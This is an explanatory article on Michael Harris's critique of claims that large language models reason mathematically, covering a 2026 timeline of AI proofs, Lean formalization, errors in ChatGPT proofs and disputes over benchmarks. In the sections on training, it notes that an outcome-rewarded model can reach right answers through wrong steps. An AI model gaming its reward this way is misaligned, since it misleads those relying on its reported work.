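# Michael Harris on large language models and claims of machine mathematical reasoning

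## Michael Harris and the claims he answers

Michael Harris is an American number theorist, born in Philadelphia in 1954, who has taught at Columbia University since 2013. He also writes Silicon Reckoner, a newsletter about the attempt to hand mathematical work over to machines. He started it in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next five years, AI companies went from offering programs that could not reliably tell a prime number from a composite one to publishing proofs of problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Harris wrote about the programs' mistakes during that time, but he wrote more about how companies and journalists describe mathematics when they announce that a machine can do it.

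Harris's own research belongs to the Langlands program, a network of conjectures that Robert Langlands began in the late 1960s. They predict an exact correspondence between symmetries among the solutions of polynomial equations and automorphic forms, a class of highly symmetric functions from analysis. Where mathematicians have proved such a correspondence, they can translate a question about whole numbers into analysis and sometimes answer it there. In 2001 Harris and Richard Taylor proved the local Langlands conjecture for GL(n), a case that concerns number systems built around a single prime. With Taylor, Laurent Clozel and Nicholas Shepherd-Barron, he then proved, under mild assumptions, the Sato–Tate conjecture, which describes how the number of solutions of a cubic equation modulo a prime varies from prime to prime. Harris, Taylor, Thomas Barnet-Lamb and David Geraghty completed that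 proof in 2011.

His book *Mathematics without Apologies: Portrait of a Problematic Vocation* came out in 2015. In much of it, he attacks the habit of calling mathematics "useful" without asking whom it is useful to, and one chapter covers the training of mathematicians who go on to work for hedge funds. He treats the word "progress" with the same suspicion in his newsletter.

### Silicon Reckoner

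Harris set out his purpose in Silicon Reckoner's founding post, *zeroth day*. He observed that nearly every mathematician who wrote about programs that check or find proofs asked whether they would make mathematics better at reaching its goals. Harris thinks that question makes no sense. If mechanization changes mathematics as deeply as its promoters expect, it will also change what people take the goals of mathematics to be, and then nobody can use the old goals to measure the improvement. One can still ask whether mechanization is a good thing, but the answer has to come partly from ethics and politics.

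The argument proves less than it seems to, because some goals are stable enough to serve as a measure. Mathematicians in both 1900 and 2026 wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis was true. But Harris also has a practical worry. The people who decide what to fund judge by utility, and he expects them to declare his vocation obsolete unless mathematicians can say why human mathematics is good in itself.

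Harris also set himself some rules. He would not predict that mathematicians will never submit to automated proof checkers, "because I am not a fortune-teller". He would not declare that anything "is not mathematics", though he would ask who is entitled to say so. He would deny all technical understanding of the software, even where he had a fair idea of how it worked, and he would present the positions he most disliked in their strongest form. In the same post he accepted that mechanization is part of the future of mathematics, but doubted that it had to be the whole of it. Because he never said that the machines would fail, their success would not by itself refute him.

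Harris calls Silicon Reckoner "opinionated" on his Columbia web page and promises new texts every two weeks. The newsletter directory Reletter, in its entry *Silicon Reckoner*, lists 125 issues, all free. He has made the case elsewhere too. In May 2022 he wrote a history of machines in mathematics for the French magazine *Pour la Science*, and he later posted the first half of his original draft on Silicon Reckoner as *Mathematicians challenged by machines*. A list that the mathematician Antoine Chambert-Loir (2024) shared with users of proof-checking software includes Harris's article for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, "Automation compels mathematicians to reflect on our values".

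The best account of who reads Harris is his own, from August 2026. In Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip* he describes a number theory conference at the University of Utah where graduate students and senior colleagues told him they read him regularly, and several said they agreed with all of it. Harris concludes that his views match those of most mathematicians, at least in his area. That is thin evidence, because people who seek out an author tend to like the work, and he also reports that all four colleagues at one lunch subscribed to commercial AI services and used them in their research. In Silicon Reckoner's *Replies to my fan mail* he answers less friendly readers, who use Lean, the most widely used language and program for writing and checking formal proofs, and had taken the newsletter as an attack on them. He told them it was not about them or any one branch of the project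 to mechanize mathematics.

### What the programs are

A large language model (LLM) is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. In training, the program receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Over a text of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, developers try to make this quantity small:

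$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The training loss is small when the model assigns high probability to each token in the original text. The formula has no term for truth, so the model can assign a higher probability to a false sentence in a familiar form than to a true one in an unusual form. As a result, it can produce text that looks like a proof but is not one.

A reasoning model is an LLM that developers have trained further, largely by rewarding answers that can be checked, to work through long intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are early examples. In this further training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes out a whole attempt $y$, including both working and answer, and a checking procedure gives it a reward $R(y)$, for instance 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes rewarded attempts more probable,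 so the objective is to increase the average reward $\mathbb{E}[R(y)]$ rather than resemblance to existing text. In a passage quoted in software developer Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, OpenAI credits reinforcement learning with o1's ability to correct mistakes and drop an approach that is not working. Willison accepts that the method goes beyond next-token prediction but dislikes the word "reasoning", which he thinks lacks a robust definition for LLMs.

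ChatGPT in 2022 also had further training, but on people's ratings of its replies rather than on whether its mathematics was correct. The objection that such a program only predicts plausible text was therefore fair against it, but needs restating for o1 and later models. The objection still applies in part, because a model rewarded for the right final answer can get there through wrong steps.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to score and compare AI models. One of the hardest in mathematics is FrontierMath, a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the set holds 338 problems after a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of them, so scores from before and after the update do not measure quite the same thing.

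A formal proof is written in a fixed logical language so that a computer can check every step. John Harrison adds in *Formal Proof* that the language allows only a fixed set of steps, which makes the checking mechanical. Formalization translates ordinary mathematical writing into that form. Harris illustrates this in "Knowledge Collapse", a June 2026 essay in Boston Review, with an argument that circulates among mathematicians: people said that AI would never solve the game of Go, AlphaZero solved it, Go is a game, mathematics is a game, and therefore AI will solve mathematics. He then replaces the words with symbols. Once "Go" and "mathematics" are only letters, anyone can see that the conclusion does not follow, because no line states that what holds for one game holds for every other. A program could find the same gap without any information about Go or mathematics.

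### The claims, by date

Companies and researchers were making promises about mathematics long before ChatGPT. Harris recalls in the same essay that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, predicted in the 1950s that computers would match human mathematicians within a decade. In 2019 Christian Szegedy, then at Google, forecast a superhuman AI mathematician by 2029. Harris had opened his newsletter with a remark about AI's long record of missed deadlines. The remark is fair to Newell and Simon's prediction, but Szegedy's looks much more plausible after the events at the end of this list.

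- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which writes proofs on request, including a false one about prime numbers that Harris quoted.
- September 2024: OpenAI presents o1 as a model that reasons.
- December 2024: OpenAI reports that o3 solves about a quarter of FrontierMath, where earlier models had solved almost nothing.
- July 2025: Gemini and an OpenAI model each score 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, as Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.
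- February 2026: AI systems solve more than half of the ten problems in First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test them on unpublished questions from their own research, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.
- May 2026: OpenAI announces a counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture.
- August 2026: OpenAI has solved ten problems whose main results had not moved for at least a decade, as described by Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.
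- September 2026: OpenAI resolves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a prize of a million dollars.
- October 2026: OpenAI releases 722 papers that its models generated, by the count of Tsingos (2026), in *Math Is Still Worth Studying in the Age of AI*.
- November 2026: Levent Alpöge of Anthropic releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, and the Lean community certifies it the next day.

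Up to the summer of 2025, the companies cited as evidence problems whose answers someone already knew. In 2026 they cited open problems, and a comment Harris made about the earlier problems may not apply to these.

OpenAI put the cost of each of its ten August results at under $2,000, but Willison remarked that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reports that OpenAI's agents reached their resolution of the problem about 88 hours after launch, and that formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Willison also describes a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems with Alpöge for almost a year, and he says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after news of their work had reached the company.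 Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole, though neither this complaint nor Buckmaster's is that the proof is wrong.

### Which systems Harris wrote about

Harris took up ChatGPT's mathematics more directly than that of any other system. He reproduced an exchange in which Alley Stoughton questioned it about primes, and *ChatGPT addresses certain problems involving prime numbers*, a New York University page, repeats the exchange and credits his blog. By 2026 he was using ChatGPT more as a point of comparison. "Knowledge Collapse" compares the memory used to train it with the 5 kilobytes of the Cambridge computer that Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used to arrive at their conjecture in the early 1960s.

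Harris seems to have written little about the reasoning models by name. None of his post titles between March and early August 2025 mentions o1, o3 or Gemini, although o3 was then new and the Olympiad results came out in July. Titles are weak evidence, and several of these posts are about benchmarks, so he may well discuss the models in the posts themselves. In those months he was plainly arguing about how to test such systems in general. When he discusses the Olympiad in "Knowledge Collapse", he credits the medals to the "latest models" of DeepMind and OpenAI without naming the models.

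His response to the unit distance result follows the same pattern. In Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem*, from May 2026, he names no model and does not assess the counterexample. He writes about OpenAI's coming sale of shares, the public backlash against AI, and the nine mathematicians whose comments accompanied the announcement, most of whom he faults for passing over the politics. He also came close to a forecast, writing that working mathematicians would stay occupied with their ordinary activity for the foreseeable future. Within five months, that had proved wrong for one mathematician. After the release of the 722 papers, Tsingos reports, the Fields Medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin lamented that every problem he was working on had been solved at once.

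Harris names Claude in his August 2026 post, but as a writer of philosophy. He discusses a journal article that the model largely wrote and whether to call the model an author. The same post mentions OpenAI's construction of a non-sofic group, a long-sought object in algebra, only as the event that prompted a graduate student, Tasmin Chu, to call on mathematicians to refuse partnerships with AI companies. The post predates the Navier–Stokes proof and the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis. No reply by Harris to either has come to light, though he may have written one.

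Harris says little about particular systems, which fits his rule of disclaiming technical knowledge. Readers therefore cannot learn from him how much better o3 was than ChatGPT, or whether a fault he found in one survived in the other. His reticence also means that much of his case does not depend on any one model. He is arguing against the idea that mechanizing the proof of theorems is the key to a general capability for reasoning. He attributes this idea to the AI industry in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026), a column he wrote to explain why he had helped draft the Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles on AI and mathematics.

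Harris's criticism of claims that machines can reason mathematically centers on three questions. The first is whether the programs' arguments are correct, and how anyone would know. The second is what the tests show, given who designs them and who publicizes the scores. The third is whether a machine that proves a theorem has advanced mathematics if, as Harris holds, the purpose of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

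## Errors, proof checking and machine reasoning

### Primes that differ by three

Harris quoted an exchange from the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, in which Alley Stoughton asked the program whether any pairs of prime numbers differ by exactly 3. It answered yes and gave five examples: (2, 5), (3, 6), (5, 8), (11, 14) and (17, 20). It then added, unasked, a proof that there are infinitely many such pairs.

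The answer "only 2 and 5" is right. If two whole numbers differ by 3, one of them is even. The only even prime is 2, so any pair of primes that differ by 3 must contain 2. The other prime must be 5, because 2 − 3 is negative.

*ChatGPT addresses certain problems involving prime numbers* reproduces the false proof in full. The proof starts from two primes $p$ and $p+3$. ChatGPT claims that $p+6$ cannot also be prime and cites Bertrand's postulate, which guarantees a prime between $n$ and $2n$ and is irrelevant here. The claim is true, but only because $p$ must be 2, which makes $p+6$ equal to 8. Next, ChatGPT writes $p+6$ as a product of two primes, $q$ and $r$. This step fails in the only possible case, since 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three prime factors. From $p < qr$ the program then infers that $p$ is smaller than both $q$ and $r$. This does not follow, and it cannot be true, because the product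 would then be at least $(p+1)^2$, which is larger than $p+6$ for every prime $p$. Finally, it asserts without justification that $q$ or $r$ equals $p+3$ and announces another pair, but this would just be the original pair, $p$ and $p+3$.

When Stoughton asked follow-up questions, ChatGPT withdrew 3 and 6, wrongly claiming that 3, rather than 6, is not prime. Asked about 8, it correctly defined a prime number and factored 8 as $2^3$. But it failed to apply that definition in its next reply, where it apologized for having listed 5 and 8 and then listed them again, along with 29 and 32, and 41 and 44.

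The exchange was out of date within months as evidence about language models in general. In April 2023 *ChatGPT 4 solved all the gotcha problems I posed* reported that GPT-4 handled every simple question that had tripped its predecessor, although one of its explanations covered only nonnegative integers when the claim was about all integers. By 2026 an amateur named Price had used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old Erdős problem about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as any set of primes, as reported in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had extended earlier mathematicians' work on the Riemann zeta function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes, but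 added that the Riemann hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution, which was accurate for about three months.

The Stoughton exchange is still a good example of an argument that has the vocabulary and layout of a proof but is wrong at nearly every step. Anyone who reads a machine's proof in English has to allow for that possibility, and later models make mistakes that are harder to spot than the number 8 in that exchange.

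### What a proof checker settles

Lean removes that danger. To put ChatGPT's argument into Lean, someone would have to derive the claim about $p+6$ from Bertrand's postulate, and the checker would reject that step. Because the statement that there are infinitely many pairs is false, Lean could accept a proof of it only if the checker had a bug or its axioms contradicted one another. So when a company releases a theorem with a Lean proof, a critic cannot rebut it by pointing out that language models make things up.

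In his Boston Review essay, Harris accepts that proof checkers reject hallucinations and confirm the logical validity of whatever they let through, but he writes that, on their own, "they do not make us wiser". He is echoing the Moscow mathematician Yuri Manin, who said that a good proof is one that makes us wiser. Harris traces the complaint to 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used 1,200 hours of computing time to prove that four colors are enough for any map. The British mathematician Frank Bonsall objected that nobody can reach a personal understanding of a proof if part of it is "hidden away in a box", though according to Harris no one seriously doubted the arguments behind the computation.

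Thomas Hales met the same discomfort with his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that grocers stack oranges as densely as possible. After years of work, the exhausted referees gave up. Hales then led Flyspeck, an eleven-year project that produced a formal proof, and declared that the referees' opinion about its correctness no longer mattered. Harris remarks that nobody claimed the project had made anyone wiser.

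Harris is right about checkers almost by definition, since they output only yes or no, but the evidence is mixed on whether people learn anything by writing formal proofs. Harris cites Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins, who teaches formalization to undergraduates and argues that the work exposes "invisible mathematics" that a proof on paper hides. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, asked for a formal check of a theorem because he had lingering doubts about its proof. Johan Commelin's team verified and even simplified the proof "without fully understanding it", according to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, which is what Harris fears. Yet Scholze said that the proof assistant, Lean, had helped in navigating a "thick jungle".

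In those cases people wrote the code. When a model writes it, nobody has to learn anything in the process, and the result can be far too long to read. The de Bruijn factor, described on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), is the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude began in August 2026, has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians can at least study the human proof of that theorem, but Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a readable version, as Romero (2026) noted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

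Harris's next step concerns the match between the formal text and the ordinary one. Journals face a flood of plausible papers written by LLMs, and one proposed remedy is to demand a machine-checkable version with every submission. Harris asks how anyone would know that the formal version expresses the same understanding as the readable one. Stoughton's question can show the difficulty. The claim that infinitely many primes $p$ have a prime partner $p+3$ looks like this in symbols:

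$$\forall n\;\exists p\;\bigl(p>n \,\wedge\, \mathrm{Prime}(p)\,\wedge\,\mathrm{Prime}(p+3)\bigr)$$

Suppose the person or program doing the translation writes "if … then" in place of the last "and":

$$\forall n\;\exists p\;\bigl((p>n \,\wedge\, \mathrm{Prime}(p))\rightarrow\mathrm{Prime}(p+3)\bigr)$$

The new statement is trivially true. For $p=4$, the condition never applies because 4 is not prime, so the implication holds. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might think that ChatGPT had been right. In *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, Bartosz Naskręcki (2026) warns that a green checkmark can certify the wrong theorem. Naskręcki co-wrote the Leiden Declaration and also teaches formalization, so this concern is not limited to people who dislike Lean.

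How much a reader must check to know what a theorem says depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and a reader can check that line even if the proof runs to millions. In Harris's own field, a theorem about automorphic forms rests on many layers of definitions, and an error in any of them changes what the theorem says, so an expert has to read them all. That is still much less to check than the whole proof. But Harris asks for the same *understanding*, not just the same statement, and no procedure could guarantee that, since even two human proofs of one theorem often convey quite different understandings.

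Andrew Blumberg, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, told Harris that human mathematicians belong to a community and care about their reputations, so colleagues tend to believe they offer proofs in good faith. Machines are under no such constraint and "can produce an endless succession of wrong proofs", which is a serious problem for a referee who has to read them in English. Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that a model's proof is also harder to check than a person's.

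Blumberg's worry mostly disappears for formal proofs, because rejecting a wrong one takes some computer time but none of the referee's. The old reliance on reputation also limited whose work mathematicians could build on. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), no researcher can verify every result they use, so mathematicians rely on people they know and journals they trust. A formal proof lets them build on a stranger's work.

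Harris has nevertheless become harsher about formalization. In Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!* he writes that, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026, he had the idea of stipulating that nobody may formalize his future articles. He wanted to express his opinion that formalizing mathematical research is "(almost always) stultifying and a waste of time". This is in tension with his earlier assurance to Lean users, in Silicon Reckoner, that the newsletter was not about them.

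When Harris suggested the idea to Hales, Hales called it irresponsible and said that such an example would eventually give industry license to build bridges that collapse and airplanes that crash. Hales later explained that he had not meant this literally and mentioned some notorious software bugs. Harris accepts the case for verifying software, but he is convinced that formalized mathematics has a future alongside autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Neither prediction settles whether a number theory paper should have a formal version, because no airplane depends on Harris's articles and a formal proof of one of them would do little for a weapons designer.

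### Mistakes in print

In August 2026, a commenter whom Harris addresses as Tony wrote under Silicon Reckoner's post about the Utah conference that almost every mathematics paper of appreciable length contains serious mistakes, not just typos. Tony does research on using AI to verify proofs in ordinary language and had found many errors in his own papers with the models' help. He offered trial refereeing to anyone without a ChatGPT subscription.

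Harris replied by quoting a question from Tasmin Chu, the graduate student who had called for a boycott of AI companies. She had asked whether a culture of folklore is more worrying than a field that depends on those companies for peer review. Harris said that he had put more than his share of mistakes into the literature without causing mathematics to collapse, and that the right kind of mistake can be a precious source of insight. When his critic objected to a culture that deliberately accepts mistakes, Harris denied wanting one and said that mistakes "have always been a driving force in the development of mathematics". The critic answered that they were talking about different things, because mistakes are natural and instructive while one is thinking, but mistakes in the published literature do not drive anything.

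The four-color problem is a fair test of this because its most famous mistake was published. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and it stood until Percy Heawood found the gap in 1890. Heawood rescued enough of the argument to show that five colors suffice, and Appel and Haken still relied on Kempe's main technique. To that extent Harris is right that a published error can be fertile. But the fertile parts were Kempe's idea and Heawood's discovery of where it failed. Nobody learned anything from the error during the eleven years before Heawood found it. A program that caught it in 1879 would have spared mathematicians that delay and left Kempe's idea intact.

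Harris's confidence that the community corrects itself is better supported. Tanswell and Berg discuss "fixable" proofs, whose errors experts could easily repair without substantial new mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, and the mathematicians who worked on it believe it contains many errors, all small. If most published mistakes are of this sort, Tony's claim that they are everywhere is compatible with Harris's view that mathematics keeps working despite them.

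One commenter in the Silicon Reckoner thread describes a preprint that went from journal to journal for four years before several LLMs all found the same serious but fixable mistake. The commenter asks for an objective assessment in place of such anecdotes, and describes a way LLM refereeing could fail. A model might break a bad argument into many small steps, each with an error that looks easy to fix, even though the fixes are incompatible. An earlier commenter proposed, as an experiment, starting a journal that promises decisions within a month and letting the community look for flaws in its reviews. Nobody in the thread had figures on how often models catch or miss errors, so the case for handing refereeing over to them rested on a few good experiences.

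Harris's critic called Chu's question about dependence a false dichotomy, arguing that universities could run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on a handful of processors that many of them already own. Harris asked who had taken care of the data and the training, a process that he said at the very least borders on copyright infringement and would have to continue. The copyright complaint is fair, but it does not show that such a university would be dependent. With the model on its own machines, the university could go on refereeing if the developer went bankrupt. But Harris has a point that his critic did not answer, because the university would need the developer again as soon as it wanted a better model.

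### Why text-trained models can do mathematics

On 29 July 2026 Timothy Chow asked the Foundations of Mathematics email list why nobody is surprised that LLMs can do mathematics. He argued that developers train these models on a vast amount of text, but nobody rewards the models for logically correct statements or punishes them for incorrect ones. Lean's library of formal mathematics is a tiny part of that text. Yet the models write advanced proofs that are usually correct, apparently without needing a proof checker while they work. Harris reports several answers in Silicon Reckoner, which have different implications for whether the models' work should be called "reasoning".

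Chow wondered whether natural language itself encodes logic, so that a model could learn logic from a large enough sample of text. Harris likes this idea. On this view, a model that learns which sentences tend to follow others also learns, to some extent, which conclusions follow from which premises. One could call that reasoning, though the logic came from the people who wrote the text, which suits Harris's view that understanding depends on a shared culture. John Stuart Mill held that the rules of logic and arithmetic derive from experience, and Gottlob Frege ridiculed him for it and built symbolic logic partly in reply. Harris enjoys the irony that Frege's logic led to the computer, and then to programs that might vindicate Mill.

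*Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, points out a complication. Most mathematicians write in natural language while understanding how it maps onto formal language. They leave most of that understanding unwritten, so a model would have to reconstruct it from the traces in the text.

Harris also offers a more suspicious answer. People have repeatedly told him that mathematicians are deeply involved in training the reasoning models, and that companies keep the extent of this secret. Some such work certainly exists. Harris recounts in Boston Review that in January 2026 a firm called Handshake AI offered members of his department $185 to $400 an hour to help train a model, though the job was to teach it to read and summarize scientific papers. If hidden experts supplied the arguments, the apparent machine reasoning would be human reasoning, stored and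 reused. The results of 2026 are strong evidence against this, because no expert could have supplied a proof for a problem that was still open. The new proofs don't rule out that experts taught the models good working habits.

Tony Feng, who according to Harris has extensive experience with frontier models, thinks that people overestimate even this. In a private message quoted in Silicon Reckoner, Feng says that most academic mathematicians who collaborate with AI companies merely give feedback, and that his own work training models "did not involve imparting any of my own expertise". He holds that, to a first approximation, mathematical intelligence really does arise from statistical pattern matching at huge scale. Feng is in a position to know, but only about work that he saw and was free to discuss.

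If Feng is right, the dispute over "reasoning" is largely about the word. Someone who thinks that reasoning requires more than pattern matching will deny that the models reason, but must then accept that a program can solve open problems without reasoning. Tanswell and Berg argue that, however reliable a model becomes, nobody can be confident that it has the same concepts as human mathematicians, and so its proofs never give properly mathematical justification. ChatGPT's use of "prime" in 2022 is a crude example of such a mismatch. In a Lean proof, however, "prime" means what Lean's library defines it to mean, whatever goes on inside the model. Tanswell and Berg deny that formalization removes the doubt about concepts, but in a formal proof that doubt is confined to the statement and its definitions, which a person can read.

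The remaining answer is that Chow's premise is out of date. Another philosopher on the list put Chow's question to Claude Fable, which replied that developers now use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, and cited a paper on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Harris dismisses this as "ancient history" because the paper dates from January 2025. The paper is not evidence of what companies did in 2026, but it shows that at least one developer was rewarding correct answers eighteen months before Chow wrote that no one did. OpenAI had already trained o1 in a similar way. Of the answers to Chow, this one gives the best grounds for speaking of reasoning, because the training rewards correct answers, though a model can still reach a correct answer through bad steps.

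Some companies close that loophole by having Lean check every step. Harmonic built its system, Aristotle, this way, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached similar performance by scaling up reasoning in ordinary language, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence*. Work at that level therefore does not require formal feedback on every step, and Chow's astonishment is partly justified after all.

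The answers are also compatible. Claude's own reply describes practice on checkable problems added to what the model learned from language. GPT-4 was already avoiding its predecessor's elementary blunders more than a year before o1 appeared, which suggests that larger-scale training on text contributed to the improvement. Measuring how much would require training the same model with and without each ingredient, which only the companies can do with their leading models. Harris jokes that only a Philosopher-King with subpoena power could learn how much mathematics goes into the training mix.

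## Benchmarks and the companies that use them

Outsiders cannot inspect what companies train their models on, so they judge the models mostly by test scores. Harris thinks the companies have too much influence over what the tests contain, and in 2025 he wrote a test of his own. He posted the first two questions on 23 April and the full list on 26 July.

In a follow-up post on Silicon Reckoner a few weeks later, Harris said he had been thinking about some of the problems himself. He thought it unlikely that anyone would solve any of them before the 2026 deadline, and promised to replace any that were solved. He did not have the answers to his questions, whereas the best-known benchmarks of the time used problems whose authors already did. No solution to any of Harris's questions, by a person or a program, has come to light. Open questions are a demanding test, but they are poorly suited to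 measuring models, because if every model fails, the problem may be too hard for everyone, and if a model produces an answer, someone has to referee it.

Harris's view had changed somewhat a year later. In July 2026 he wrote on Silicon Reckoner that he had been devising questions that he found interesting and believed current models could answer, "if I could overcome my moral repugnance". These were new questions, so he was not retracting what he had said about the old ones, but his reason for not using the models now had little to do with their abilities.

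Harris contrasts problems that might have intrinsic interest for mathematics, like his own, with benchmarks that mathematicians design to industry specifications. A company that wants to score thousands of attempts needs questions with short answers that a program can check. For instance, a program can check in a second how many solutions a particular cubic equation has modulo a particular prime. The Sato–Tate conjecture, which Harris helped to prove, describes how those numbers vary over all primes, and only a proof can establish it. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, similarly complains in the Harvard Gazette (2026) that companies often recast research questions into forms that current technology can answer.

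The contrast is a matter of degree, though. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester helped the research group Epoch AI choose problems for a benchmark of open questions. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, he says that every problem on the list interests at least some mathematicians, and that tastes differ too widely to realistically hope for more. Harris's list would presumably not interest many specialists in other fields.

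### Contests and commissioned problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for high school students. Google DeepMind's system performed at silver-medal level in 2024, but according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, people translated the problems by hand and the system ran for up to three days. The gold-medal systems of 2025 read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contest's time limit. That is a big change in one year, but Olympiad problems have solutions of a few pages that someone already knows, so nobody could tell from the medals how the models would do on a question that takes a specialist months.

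Epoch AI built FrontierMath to test models on problems closer to research mathematics. Its first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students, and a fourth is meant to challenge professional mathematicians. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20 percent of the questions by April 2025, and that Epoch then began collecting fourth-tier problems from mathematicians, who had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Companies sometimes pay such contributors about $5,000 a problem, according to The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026).

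On the first three tiers, the scores collected by Garry's List rise from 25.2 percent for o3 in December 2024 to 50 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro in early 2026. On the fourth tier, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 18.8 percent and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent. These results predate Epoch's correction of the problem set in June 2026, and OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the scores probably understate what the best systems can now do.

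Harris's suspicion about who pays for the tests has some basis here. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI funded the creation of the original FrontierMath, the benchmark on which its o3 model made headlines. The funding does not make the score wrong, but it gives readers reason to prefer a test in which no competitor has a financial interest.

Epoch owns its newer benchmark, Open Problems, outright. Nobody knows the answers to the problems, but a program called a verifier can check any proposed solution. For example, a problem might ask for an arrangement of points with some unusual property. Finding one may take years, but the verifier only has to test for the property. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains that refereeing papers written in ordinary language is laborious and error-prone even for people. It adds that the first set leans toward combinatorics and number theory because Epoch found the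 most checkable problems there. The problems are therefore real research questions, but ones whose solutions a program can check. When Epoch wrote its notes on access, it had sold the verifiers to one customer, OpenAI.

With a fixed list of open problems, anyone can also calculate a success rate by dividing the number solved by the number listed. OpenAI's August announcement did not include a success rate. In July 2026 Epoch AI said that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques, and that it hoped the list would help show when a model develops new theory.

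A single score also hides differences between fields. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Epoch AI early in 2026 that the models were "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory. He thought they were better at optimization, perhaps because OpenAI's own specialists had generated training data for it. Harris and many of his readers are number theorists, so their skepticism may partly have been an accurate judgment of the models' weakness in their own field. That judgment was soon out of date. Tsingos noted that the papers OpenAI released in October covered just about every subfield.

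### First Proof

The eleven mathematicians who started First Proof, including a Fields Medalist, wanted a test that companies had neither paid for nor designed. They chose ten problems that they had recently solved but not published, so no model could have seen the answers in training. The problems came from areas as different as number theory, symplectic topology and numerical linear algebra. In February 2026 the team released them and gave anyone with an AI system about a week to solve them. Harris welcomed the project in Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* because it gave the press a story about mathematics and AI that, for once, had no industry sponsor.

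According to Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, OpenAI solved five of First Proof's ten problems. The company said it ran its model with "limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested that the model retry. In Boston Review, Harris reports that First Proof's organizers criticized both OpenAI and DeepMind for a lack of transparency, and more harshly accused DeepMind of "undisclosed human guidance" that broke the project's rules.

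Even light guidance can change what a score means. Imagine a model that proves a certain kind of theorem in one attempt out of five. If it makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^{10}\approx 0.89.$$

If an expert picks out the good attempt, a less reliable model looks like one that is right nine times in ten. The theorem is just as true, but part of the skill was the expert's. Harris is therefore right to want the guidance disclosed, whether or not the proofs were correct.

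The organizers changed the rules for the second round. They set up a nonprofit, the First Proof Foundation, ran the tests themselves and had human referees check every answer. According to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some first-round solutions had been nearly impossible to vet, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much the mathematicians had coaxed out of the AI. The foundation accepted four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, programs that call publicly available models and organize their work. One harness came from an academic team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, one from a team at UCLA and one from a team at Princeton. The foundation turned down offers to test the companies' most advanced internal models.

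These rules address most of Harris's complaint about hidden help, but they also meant that the second round tested only publicly available systems. OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 came from an internal version of its next major model, as Willison (2026) pointed out, so a cautious verdict on the public systems would have been a poor guide to what was about to happen.

Designing a benchmark without the companies did not lead to a more pessimistic assessment of the models either. In June 2026, Balakin and 47 coauthors published 100 research-level questions in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* and concluded that the models' mathematical reasoning was "becoming impressive".

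### From Go to mathematics

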